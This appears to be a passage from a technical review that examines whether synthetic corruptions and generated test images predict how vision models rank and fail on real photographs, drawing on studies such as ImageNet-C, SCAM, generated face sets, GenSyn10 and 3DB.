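If the selection of corruptions matters, a tester might be able to improve it. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 candidate corruptions. For each pair, they trained one network on each corruption and measured how much that training helped with the other. They grouped corruptions with similar patterns of mutual benefit into six categories, including blurs, spatial changes and colour distortions. They then drew thousands of random selections and compared the accuracy drop each one caused in 21 models with the drops on five natural sets.

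Corruptions drawn from more categories gave higher correlations. The average correlation was 0.668 for six corruptions from two categories and 0.716 for six corruptions from six categories. Selections of 18 corruptions, three per category, reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. Most of this improvement came on the test sets of renditions, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C had the higher correlation, at 0.857 compared with 0.785.

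The 0.857 is not directly comparable with the 0.24 from the year before, because the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy without subtracting what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. They state that the models had comparable ordinary accuracies, but the models range from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures, for which Taori and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 69.8 and 84.2 percent. More accurate models tend to lose less on both altered and new photographs, and this alone can produce a high correlation. The correlations are therefore probably too high, but the comparison between selections is still informative because all of them used the same models.

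### What changed by 2025

Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the corruptions is hard to enforce for models trained on pictures from across the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge web collection used for training, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. In their tests of 58 models, scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off. They argue that one can no longer tell from these scores whether a model copes with unfamiliar corruptions or has seen these before.

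Their replacement uses six effects that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. This makes it a better test of how models handle unfamiliar images. It doesn't help predict performance in fog, because none of the six effects imitates a condition normally found in photographs. Earlier exposure to fog doesn't invalidate a test meant to predict that performance, as long as the model has learned to handle real fog and not just the artificial pattern.

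Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for street scenes. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, applied ImageNet-C's corruptions at the middle severity to Cityscapes photographs, and compared the scores with those on ACDC, a collection of photographs of real streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. With all 15 corruptions averaged, the correlation was 0.759. Single conditions gave very different results.

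| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted scores in real snow well, although the two look quite different to a person. Artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a tester who chose a corruption by its name or appearance would have picked the worse predictor. The poor result for night is less surprising, because changing the brightness of a daytime photograph doesn't add headlights, street lamps or dark corners.

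Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation that researchers don't need to photograph these conditions. Their results for individual conditions are evidence against that for anyone interested specifically in fog or night. The correlations are also between raw scores, so models that segment well in general will raise them, as in the study by Laugros and colleagues. The low correlation for fog is more worrying because it is low despite this effect. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the analysis with the same two kinds of images and reaches the same favourable conclusion, so it adds little independent support.

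### Handwritten and computer-written words

Unlike these studies, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) photographed scenes with a real condition, misleading words, and then imitated that condition digitally in the same scenes. A model trained on captioned pictures may label a clock as a taxi if a note beside it reads "taxi". Researchers call this a typographic attack, and they usually study it by adding words to existing pictures digitally.

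For SCAM, nine people with different smartphones took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The team made two altered versions of every photograph. In one, they painted over the word in the note's own colour. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in Roboto, a standard computer font, matching the colour of the original ink. The handwritten and computer-written versions are unusually closely matched because they share the same object, background, lighting and note position.

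The team tested 99 CLIP-type models, which measure how well a picture matches a text, and 12 chat-type models, which answer questions about a picture. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. With the word removed, most models were almost always right. Selected results, in percent correct, show how differently the models reacted to the two kinds of writing.

| Model | Word removed | Handwritten word | Computer font |
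|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, trained on LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| ViT-L-14, trained on CommonPool | 99.5 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B (chat-type) | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o (chat-type) | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the artificial attacks closely resemble the real ones and are a reliable proxy for them. The broad effects do match, in that both kinds of writing mislead most models and a model that resists one usually resists the other. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.95 for the twelve chat-type models and about the same for the ten CLIP-type models in the paper's main table. General accuracy can't explain these correlations, because all these models score between 97 and 100 percent without the word.

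The altered pictures don't reliably predict the level of accuracy on real photographs. Across all the CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with handwriting and 36 points with the computer font. The first two models in the table are equally accurate with handwriting but 12 points apart with the font, so a buyer who relied on the altered pictures would see a large difference where the real photographs show none. Eight of the twelve chat-type models did better with the font than with handwriting, the opposite of the usual pattern for CLIP-type models. Adding the same number of points to every score therefore wouldn't correct the altered test.

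The researchers also counted how often each model was right on both versions of a scene. These are the averages per model, leaving out CLIP-type models that scored 90 percent or less without the word.

| | CLIP-type | Chat-type |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 648 | 741 |
| Right only with handwriting | 154 | 96 |
| Right only with computer font | 18 | 124 |
| Wrong on both versions | 341 | 201 |

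The computer font and handwriting give the same result for 85 percent of the scenes with CLIP-type models and 81 percent with chat-type models (chance-corrected kappas of roughly 0.69 and 0.52). With CLIP-type models, nearly all the disagreements are scenes where the font causes a failure and handwriting doesn't. The font catches 95 percent of the failures that handwriting causes, but 31 percent of the failures it produces don't occur with handwriting. With chat-type models, the font catches only 62 percent of the failures that handwriting causes, so a good result is much weaker evidence that the model would do well with a handwritten note.

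A CLIP-type model with these average counts would be 11.7 points less accurate with the font. Because there are so many twins, the 90 percent interval for that gap is narrow, at about 10 to 13.5 points, and falls far outside a margin of 3 or even 5 points. If "closely resemble" refers to scores, it is too strong for these models.

A second collection of real photographs gives a rough baseline for how much accuracy differs between real test sets. Westerhoff and colleagues ran the same models on RTA-100, an earlier collection of 1,000 photographs with misleading words. For the ten CLIP-type models in the main table, accuracy on the handwritten photographs differed from accuracy on the computer-written versions by 12 points on average, and from accuracy on RTA-100 by 7. For the chat-type models, the differences were 3.5 and about 3 points. So the altered pictures come about as close to the handwritten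 results as RTA-100 does for chat-type models, but not for CLIP-type ones. This comparison favors the altered pictures, because they show the same objects and words as the handwritten photographs, while RTA-100 shows different ones.

The gap may exist because print is easier to read than handwriting. Many of these networks divide a picture into square patches, and larger patches preserve less detail. Among OpenAI's models, the gap between handwriting and font was 27 points with 32-pixel patches, 19 with 16-pixel patches, and 14 with 14-pixel patches. The coarser networks may often have failed to read the handwritten word but had no trouble with the printed one. However, the models also differ in size, and this explanation doesn't cover the chat-type models that did better with the font. An easy test would be to put the words back in several fonts, including some that imitate handwriting,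 and see whether the gap shrinks. The researchers deliberately used a single font for simplicity.

Painting over the note creates a smaller unintended difference, because both altered versions have an even patch of colour where the real paper has shadows and creases. A photograph of each object beside a blank note would have shown whether this matters.

The photographs in SCAM are also staged. The cameras and rooms vary, but the contributors chose the object, the word and the position of the note. The comparison therefore shows how well a computer font can replace handwriting on a sticky note, but not how often words mislead a model in a shop or on a street, where the writing may be a brand name, a torn poster or a partly hidden sign.

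### Why the studies disagree

Taori and colleagues found almost no connection where SCAM found a strong one, largely because they compared an alteration with photographs that don't contain the same condition. A model's tolerance of artificial noise has no obvious bearing on how it handles a new collection of clear photographs. In SCAM, the altered and real versions contain the same word in the same place. The comparisons using blurred photographs and snowy streets fall between these two cases, because they match the condition but not the scene. Even when an alteration has the same name as the real condition, performance on one may not predict performance on the other, as with fog.

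Correlations also depend on how widely the results vary. In SCAM's main table, accuracy with handwriting ranges from 34 to 97 percent, whereas effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varied. The two correlations would therefore differ even if the altered pictures imitated real ones equally well.

Nobody has yet combined the strengths of both approaches for fog and night. ACDC includes matching views of its scenes in normal conditions. A tester could add artificial fog to the clear view, compare models' scores on it with their scores on the foggy photograph of the same street, and subtract what each model's clear-weather score predicts. This would separate a model's handling of fog from its general ability, which the correlation of 0.349 does not do.

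## Do generated test sets rank models in the same order as real ones?

Many test sets now consist of images generated from scratch rather than altered photographs. The best generated face sets match a real set's ranking of recognition models about as closely as another real set does. Others produce an order unrelated to the real one or partly reversed. Rankings are least reliable when some of the models have learned from the same generator that made the test.

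### How face verification is scored

A face-verification model turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the model outputs "same person". Testers run the model on genuine pairs, which show one person twice, and on impostor pairs, which show two different people. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs the model accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs it rejects. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

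The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostor pairs a model accepts equals the share of genuine pairs it rejects. It is convenient for comparing models, but a border gate would normally use a much stricter threshold, because letting in an impostor is worse than asking a traveller to try again. Testers also report how many genuine pairs a model rejects when the threshold lets through 1 impostor pair in 100, 1 in 1,000, or none.

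Even real test sets don't always rank two strong models in the same order. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 uncontrolled photographs of 5,749 people, was the standard face recognition test for years, but it is now so easy that it no longer separates good models. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists a network that scored 99.82 percent on LFW after training on one large photo collection and 99.80 percent after training on another, a difference of about one of the 6,000 test pairs. The first version also scored higher on AgeDB, whose pairs have an age gap of about 30 years, but the second scored slightly higher on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles.

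### Twelve generated face sets

In July 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues published the most thorough comparison so far. They ran 24 finished models on seven real collections and twelve generated ones. The real collections were LFW, AgeDB, CFP-FP, two variants of LFW with harder pairs, and IJB-B and IJB-C, which include video frames. The twelve generated sets make up most of the generated face data available to researchers. They drew 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs at random from each generated set.

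They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each generated set and each real one, and averaged it over the seven real sets. The "overall" column below is the mean over four measures: the equal error rate and the false non-match rate at the three stricter thresholds. The last column is the average Fréchet distance to five of the real collections.

| Generated set | Equal error rate | No false matches | Overall | Fréchet distance |
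|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 40 |
| Vec2Face | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 69 |
| DCFace | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 46 |
| Digi2Real | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 113 |
| HyperFace | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 73 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 36 |
| SynFace | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 162 |
| IDiff-Face | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 66 |
| SFace2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 148 |
| Langevin-DisCo | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 82 |
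| SynMulti-PIE | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 149 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.38 | −0.56 | −0.52 | 301 |

MorphFace and Vec2Face are clearly the best at reproducing the order in which real collections rank models. For plain accuracy, their rank correlations with the real collections were above 0.85, only slightly below those between pairs of real collections.

Pearson's correlation would have hidden most of these differences. For the equal error rate, SynMulti-PIE has a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the real collections but a rank correlation of −0.10. For CemiFace, the figures are 0.97 and 0.65. This is probably because a few models are much weaker than the rest on every set. Those models have the most influence on Pearson's r, as model E did in the invented example of five models, so r stays high even though the order of the other models is largely lost.

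Agreement is weaker at the threshold that allows no false matches. Among the 3,000 impostor pairs, a single pair determines that threshold, the two supposedly different people whom the model scores as most similar. One lookalike or labelling mistake can therefore change a model's result. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the generated sets' weaker agreement to an unnatural number of very similar impostor pairs. But the real collections are unstable too. Their average correlations with each other range from 0.58 to 0.78, so MorphFace, at 0.79, does as well as a real collection. For individual pairings, the 95 percent intervals reach down to 0.31 for MorphFace, 0.23 for Vec2Face and 0.08 for one of the real sets. Because the real-to-real baseline is so unstable at this threshold, matching it is only weak evidence in a generated set's favour.

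The scores agree less well than the rankings. For both MorphFace and Vec2Face, the mean absolute error was about 3 points for accuracy and 3.6 points for the equal error rate. It rose to between 11 and 12 points at 1 false match in 1,000, and to 24 points with no false matches. The researchers recommend using the two generated sets in place of real ones to measure accuracy and equal error rate, and using them to rank models on the other measures.

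The recommendation for accuracy is reasonable for weak models but not for strong ones. *Beyond Real Faces* lists a model trained on IDiff-Face images that scores 98 percent on LFW and averages 86 percent on four other real collections, so a 3-point error is small by comparison. But the best models make fewer than 2 errors per 100 pairs on several real collections, so a 3-point error could more than double their apparent error rate.

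### Why the sets built for testing did worst

Only two of the twelve sets, SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k, were designed for testing. The others were designed as training data.

Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021) introduced SynMulti-PIE in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*. They used StyleGAN2, an early generator of photorealistic faces, and varied factors such as pose by moving in fixed directions through its internal representation. They reported that error rates and system rankings were often similar to those on a real dataset. Five years later, the average rank correlation was 0.03. Both results can be right, because the 2021 comparison used different recognition systems and covered only 64 generated identities. Models that differ a lot are also easy to rank, and the differences may have narrowed as models improved.

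The similarity scores suggest what went wrong. In a useful test, a better model separates genuine pairs from impostor pairs more cleanly. On SynMulti-PIE, the scores of the two groups overlapped by nearly the same amount whether the model was good or bad. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that some of its genuine pairs look too different for any reasonable model to match, while others are too alike to challenge any model, so neither kind helps to rank models.

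ControlFace10k has a different fault. It contains a frontal view and two profiles for each of 3,336 generated people, and many of these people look alike. The resemblance would explain a correlation near zero but not one of −0.52. Models that are better at ignoring pose and lighting may give higher similarity scores to pairs of near-identical faces labeled as different people, which would count as errors. The researchers didn't test this, but a simple check would be to have people label a sample of these high-scoring impostor pairs.

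The training sets may have done better because their makers had to test them. Anyone who proposes a generated training set trains a model on it and reports the model's accuracy on real faces, which confused identities would lower. A generated test set can be published without such a check. The sets that rank models well also tend to be the best for training, which fits this explanation. SynFace is an exception: it is weak for training but middling for testing.

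### Why the Fréchet distance didn't pick the winner

CemiFace is closest to the real collections by Fréchet distance but places only sixth at ranking models, while Vec2Face is almost twice as far away and ties for first. Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed the distance with features from a face-recognition network instead of Inception, which should have made it more relevant.

They conclude that a low distance is necessary but not sufficient for a good test. "Necessary" is a little strong, because Digi2Real has a distance of 113 and ranks models better than CemiFace does. SynFace, at 162, also ranks them slightly better than IDiff-Face, at 66. Across all twelve sets, the rank correlation between a low distance and good ranking is about 0.67, so a tester can use the distance to help reject the worst sets but not to choose among the better ones.

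This is also to be expected, because the Fréchet distance compares two pools of pictures without regard to who is in them. Shuffling all the names in MorphFace would leave its distance to LFW unchanged but make the test worthless, because most "genuine" pairs would then show different people. Verification depends on how much pictures of one person vary and how much different people resemble each other.

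### How much a correlation of 0.87 tells a buyer

The 24 models vary widely in quality. Some were trained on millions of photographs, while seven were trained only on generated faces. A test set can have a high rank correlation just because it separates such groups. Suppose those seven were the weakest models, and a test always ranked them last but otherwise ordered the models at random. Its rank correlation with the true order would average 0.62, about the same as for SynFace or IDiff-Face.

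A test could reach a correlation like MorphFace's 0.87 just by sorting the models into thirds. If it always separated the eight best, eight middling and eight worst models, but ordered the models within each third at random, its correlation would average 0.89. A correlation of 0.87 is therefore good evidence that a generated set can distinguish a strong model from a weak one. It is little evidence that the set can distinguish between two models from the top third, which is the choice most buyers face. The same applies to the correlations between real collections. Repeating the analysis on only the best eight or ten models would be a fairer test for that purpose.

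Another problem is that some of the generators that made test sets also made training data for the seven models trained on generated faces. Two of these models were trained on HSFace, a collection made with Vec2Face, and others on IDiff-Face, HyperFace and Langevin-DisCo. A model is likely to do too well on faces from the generator that made its training data, which moves it up the ranking and lowers that set's agreement with the real collections. This can't explain why MorphFace did well, since none of the 24 models were trained on it, but it may have made HyperFace, IDiff-Face and Langevin-DisCo look worse than they are.

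The seven real collections also aren't independent of each other. LFW overlaps with its two variants, and IJB-C extends IJB-B, so an average over all seven gives these two families more weight than AgeDB or CFP-FP.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose criteria for accepting future generated face sets. Models' accuracies on a generated set should correlate with their accuracies on real collections, with both Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ above 0.9 and the lower ends of their 95 percent intervals above 0.75. They also apply the real-to-real baseline, including at the stricter thresholds for false matches.

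The fixed thresholds rest on this one experiment. The lower ends of the intervals for Pearson's r between real collections ran from 0.77 to 0.97, so 0.75 is roughly the worst case among real pairs. The researchers say that suitable values depend on how many models are compared and which ones. By Fisher's formula, a set with an r of exactly 0.9 would need at least 19 models for the lower end of its interval to reach 0.75, and with ten models r would have to be about 0.94. A tester could also make any set look better by adding a few very weak models. MorphFace and Vec2Face, whose rank correlations are described only as above 0.85, may miss the 0.9 threshold for some real collections. The rule about real-to-real disagreement is more useful than the fixed thresholds because it adjusts to the models being compared.

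### When a model has learned from the generator

A face model trained on HSFace and tested on Vec2Face is a mild case of a general problem, and the effect can be much larger with text-to-image generators. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a separate classifier on images from each of thirteen generators, using 200 ImageNet classes with 500 images per class and only the class name in the prompt. They tested each classifier on new images from its own generator and on real photographs. These are some of the results, in percent correct.

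| Training images | New images from the same generator | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6 | 45.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6 | 39.4 |
| Flux-dev | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 97.9 | 9.9 |
| SDXL Turbo | 99.2 | 10.3 |

The same network scored 73 percent on photographs after training on photographs. If each of the thirteen developers had tested only on images from their own generator, the classifiers with the higher scores would have tended to be the ones that did worse on photographs. The rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.77 over all thirteen.

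The test images were new, so the classifiers had not just memorised their training images. The researchers suggest that many generators draw each class in a narrow, typical way, with the object in the centre and a plain or blurred background, which makes the classes easy to tell apart. A classifier can then reach 99 percent accuracy with rules that fail on ordinary photographs. Other tasks show the same effect. A segmentation model trained on Qwen-Image pictures scored 93.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct regions on new Qwen-Image pictures, but 12.6 on photographs.

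Each classifier in this experiment had a different test set, so some of the inflation comes from easy images and some from familiarity with the generator. *GenSyn10* allows a cleaner comparison because it tests every model on the same two image sets. One contains the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, and the other contains images of the same ten classes generated by FLUX.2, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image.

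Seventeen classifiers trained on photographs ranked in almost the same order on the generated images as on real photographs, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Swin-Base was the best on both, scoring 98.8 percent on photographs and 96.9 percent on generated images, and MNASNet was the worst on both, with 81.7 and 74.3 percent. Any two models that swapped order on the generated images were within 1.6 points of each other on the photographs.

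Part of this agreement again comes from groups that are easy to separate. Seven of the classifiers were already trained on the tiny photographs, and they lost 7 to 9 points on the generated images. Most of the others were first trained on the much larger ImageNet and lost only 2 to 4. Within the group of seven, the rank correlation is about 0.5, but their scores on the photographs differ by at most 1.2 points, so ranking them wrongly would make little difference.

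GenSyn10 may also be an unusually favourable case. Its prompts varied the subtype, setting, viewpoint, light and pose, so the images were more diverse than those made from a class name alone. Its makers also shrank every image from 512 to 32 pixels across. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that fine texture is the least realistic part of generated images, and shrinking removes most of it. At full size, the ranking of models might match the ranking on real photographs less closely.

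*GenSyn10* then trained all seventeen classifiers further on generated images and repeated both tests. The percent-correct scores of four classifiers show the range of results.

| Classifier | Photographs, before | Generated, before | Photographs, after | Generated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.8 | 96.9 | 94.5 | 99.8 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.1 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 98.3 | 96.4 | 73.6 | 99.8 |
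| ResNet-50 | 93.7 | 84.7 | 52.0 | 98.7 |

Ranking all 34 versions of the models, seventeen original and seventeen retrained, by their scores on the generated test puts sixteen of the retrained versions above every original. On photographs, sixteen of the seventeen models did worse after retraining, and only ViT-Base/16 gained slightly. ResNet-50, for example, gained 14 points on the generated test after retraining but lost more than 41 on photographs.

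Among the retrained classifiers alone, the generated test still gives roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This is consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which 90 networks trained on generated images had closely related error rates on those images and on photographs. A generated test can rank models if all or none of them were trained on the generator's images. It fails when only some were, because that training then affects the scores more than the models' skill does.

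It is becoming hard to avoid testing models that may have been trained on pictures from the same generator as the test set, because developers of large models rarely publish a full list of their training images and generated pictures are now common on the web. A tester can reduce the risk by using several generators, including one released after the models were trained, and checking whether any model moves far up or down the ranking when the generator changes.

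### Checks inside vision-language benchmarks

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are especially likely to have seen generated images in training. Several 2026 benchmarks for these models include generated images and a small check against photographs, though the checks differ in what they can show.

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask models to rate how morally acceptable an action is in a pictured situation, such as accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 3 made the 8,444 pictures. To check whether the generated style affected the results, the researchers also tested models on 1,000 real photographs with matching captions. The main score, which measures whether the actions a model rates highest are also rated highly by people, changed by at most 0.01. On the photographs, Kendall's tau between the models'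 and people's rankings was about 0.69. Tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so about 84 percent of pairs agree if there are no ties.

That tau compares a model's ordering of actions with people's ordering, on photographs only. It doesn't measure whether the six tested models rank in the same order on generated images as on real ones. The stability of the main score is also weak evidence that they do, because the score lies between 0.93 and 0.95 for every model, and Park and colleagues warn that it overstates how well models do.

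Park and colleagues' stricter score is the share of correct choices between two actions in the same picture. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the six models scored between 0.55 and 0.59, a range of less than 4 points. Switching generators changed a single model's score by up to 5.3 points. Some of that change may come from the situations each generator depicted, since people's ratings also differed between the two generators' pictures. Either way, the order of the models could depend on the generator. Repeating the stricter comparison on the 1,000 photographs would be more informative than the published check. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs can't rule out differences in visual style, in how the generators depict people, or in the mix of situations.

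*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* directly compared the order of seven models on real and generated city scenes and found it unchanged. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 5,040. However, the models were not close in performance. Their overall agreement with the Montreal residents who labelled the images ranged from 0.16 to 0.31.

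All seven models agreed less with the residents on the generated scenes than on the photographs. This result is harder to interpret because the two sets show different places, and the generated scenes may be more difficult. Only one to three residents labelled each picture. If they found the generated scenes more ambiguous, their labels would be less consistent, which would lower every model's agreement with them even if the models performed equally well on both sets. Comparing how often residents agreed with each other on each set would help to distinguish between these explanations.

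In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better on images it generated itself. Each question in their benchmark, MIMO-Bench, is about one object in a crowded scene, such as the colour of one plant pot among dozens. Some scenes are photographs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the others. In a small trial on the generated scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no visible advantage. It got 47.7 percent right, while three models from other developers got between 45.1 and 49.7 percent.

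Two newer Gemini models did. These are results from the full benchmark, in percent correct.

| | Photographs | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6 | 50.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained more than 25 points on the generated scenes. The next largest gain was 12 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and several models did slightly worse. When Mundra and colleagues shuffled and replaced the answer options, the two scores moved by no more than 3 points. They treat the gain as an unexplained anomaly, not evidence of real ability.

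One possible explanation is that the newer Gemini models learned from pictures made by the older one, as the retrained classifiers in GenSyn10 learned from their generators. The benchmark cannot confirm this. The photographs also have a higher resolution and mostly show outdoor scenes, while many of the generated scenes are interiors. A model that was good at interiors would gain too, although that would not easily explain why only these two gained so much. Testing the models on the same interiors drawn by another company's generator would separate the explanations. If the two models kept their lead there, familiarity with Gemini's images could not be the reason.

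Whatever the cause, the generated scenes rank models quite differently from the photographs. The rank correlation between the two halves of the benchmark is about 0.65 across all 22 models and settings. A buyer who relied on the generated scenes would choose Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranks eighth on the photographs, 7 points behind the best model.

A tester doesn't need many photographs to find a problem of this size. With 100 questions about photographs and 100 about generated scenes, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 25 points stands out, especially if the other models show no similar gain. Separating two models that are 2 points apart requires far more photographs, unless the tester uses them to correct the generated scores instead of ranking the models on the photographs alone.

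## When a generated image makes a model fail, does a photograph do the same?

In the most direct check so far, models gave the same result on photographs of rebuilt scenes as on the renderings 85 percent of the time. For many other reported failures, nobody has tried a photograph. Some of these failures occurred because the generator drew the wrong object or changed more than the tester asked for.

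### How a search for failures works

The tester generates many variants of a scene, keeps those the model gets wrong, and looks for something they have in common. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that does this with 3D renderings. The user supplies a digital object, a set of surroundings and a list of things to vary, such as pose, zoom and surface texture. The toolkit renders the combinations and records the model's output for each.

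The researchers tested ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, on images of a coffee mug in 408 different surroundings. The model recognized the mug best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are much more common. A model that relied on familiar surroundings should have shown the opposite pattern. Skies and fields are also plain, and the model misclassified the mug more often in front of backgrounds with more edges, so clutter is a better explanation.

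Accuracy also fell when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the model relied on the coffee. They rendered the mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The model gave the same output for every liquid from only 20.7 percent of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to output "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One researcher went from the suspicion to this result in less than a day. However, the liquids were all digital, and a few photographs of a real mug would have been easy to add.

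A suspicious pattern can also arise by chance. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of images wrong against every background, and a tester tries 500 backgrounds with 20 images each. Five or six backgrounds will show an error rate of 30 percent or more by chance. The tester therefore needs to check any pattern on new images. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) automated this step in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. A captioning model describes the misclassified images, the generator makes more images from each description, and the tester checks whether the model misclassifies these more often than expected. The researchers report that the failures they found also occurred with other generators and with real images from Google Image Search.

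### Rebuilding the scenes in a studio

For the physical test, Leclerc and colleagues made a detailed 3D model of a studio room and collected real objects that they could also render. For each object, they selected five renderings that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then put the real object in the actual studio. A phone app laid a transparent copy of the rendering over the camera view so they could match the position and angle before taking the photograph.

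In 85 percent of cases, the model was either right on both the generated image and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was higher for objects such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metal ones such as the hammer and the drill. A 3D scan tends to record reflections as part of an object's colour, so the researchers had to adjust the surfaces by hand. They think more precise adjustment might raise the agreement. With only ten photographs per object, the differences between objects are uncertain.

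Half of the selected renderings were failures, so chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, and 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.7. A model isn't normally wrong half the time, so the 85 percent has different implications for an ordinary test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model fails on 100 of 1,000 renderings and that the 85 percent applies equally to failures and successes.

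| | Rendering right | Rendering wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph right | 765 | 15 | 780 |
| Photograph wrong | 135 | 85 | 220 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Failures on renderings still carry over to photographs 85 percent of the time, but the renderings reveal only 85 of the 220 failures on photographs, or 39 percent. As with the 250 invented twins earlier, finding few failures on renderings is poor evidence that a model has few on photographs.

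The result comes from one model and one room. The researchers carefully copied the studio's shapes, materials and lighting, but the 408 surroundings for the mug came from a website and had no real counterpart to check against. They report no second photograph of each scene, and some of the 15 percent disagreement might also occur between two photographs taken a few centimetres apart.

The test also concerns individual objects, so renderings can predict how a model handles one particular bowl without predicting how it handles bowls in general. On a plain white background, ResNet-18 recognised the rendered bowl 17.5 percent of the time and the rendered mug 13.4 percent, compared with 84 and 42 percent for ImageNet photographs of bowls and mugs. Yet the bowl and the mug were among the more reliable objects in the studio.

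### A real failure with the wrong explanation

A tester can find a real weakness and misidentify its cause. The classifier that scored 2 percent on plates in grass had a serious problem, but much more with empty plates than with grass. A developer who trusted the first result might have collected thousands of picnic photographs for training, which would have fixed the problem only if the plates in them were empty.

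Vendrow and colleagues separated the two causes by using Textual Inversion to fit a new word for "plate" to ImageNet's training photographs. They did the same for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and published the words as ImageNet\*. Fitting also corrected details that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as the columns of arch bridges.

The researchers photographed a real plate both full and empty, on a table and in the grass, covering all four combinations. If they had photographed only a full plate on a table and an empty one in the grass, they couldn't have told which change mattered. The results suggested that the emptiness did. The researchers show the model's output for individual pictures but don't report its accuracy over many plates, so this confirms the cause but not the size of the effect.

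Generated plates of blueberries also lowered accuracy considerably, so emptiness may not be the full explanation either. Perhaps the classifier depends on seeing the kinds of meals that are common in ImageNet.

Whether a plate's emptiness counts as an unintended difference depends on what the tester wants to know. It spoils a test of the effect of grass. But a dishwashing robot mostly handles empty plates, and testing its model with a generator fitted to ImageNet's full plates would miss a weakness on empty ones.

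The generated scenes in *What's in Common?* were as complex as its photographs but harder for models, though the gap was smaller for weaker models. The reason could be the backgrounds, the object sizes or an unfamiliar style. Generating some scenes with ordinary tables and correctly sized objects would show how much each difference contributes.

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes planning such comparisons in advance, as agricultural and industrial researchers do. The tester varies several factors according to a schedule that keeps them independent, then computes for each factor

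F = (variation in error between the levels of the factor) / (variation within each level).

A large F means that the model's error depends on the factor being tested. Sarkar tried this on simple coloured shapes, using a generator with a deliberate fault that made the object's size change whenever the drawing style changed. Switching from a faultless generator to this one raised F for style from 2.4 to 7.1 and lowered F for size from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester with only the faulty generator would have blamed the style for errors that partly came from size. This comparison requires a faultless generator, which nobody has for photorealistic images. Measuring the object's size in each picture would be a more practical way to find the fault.

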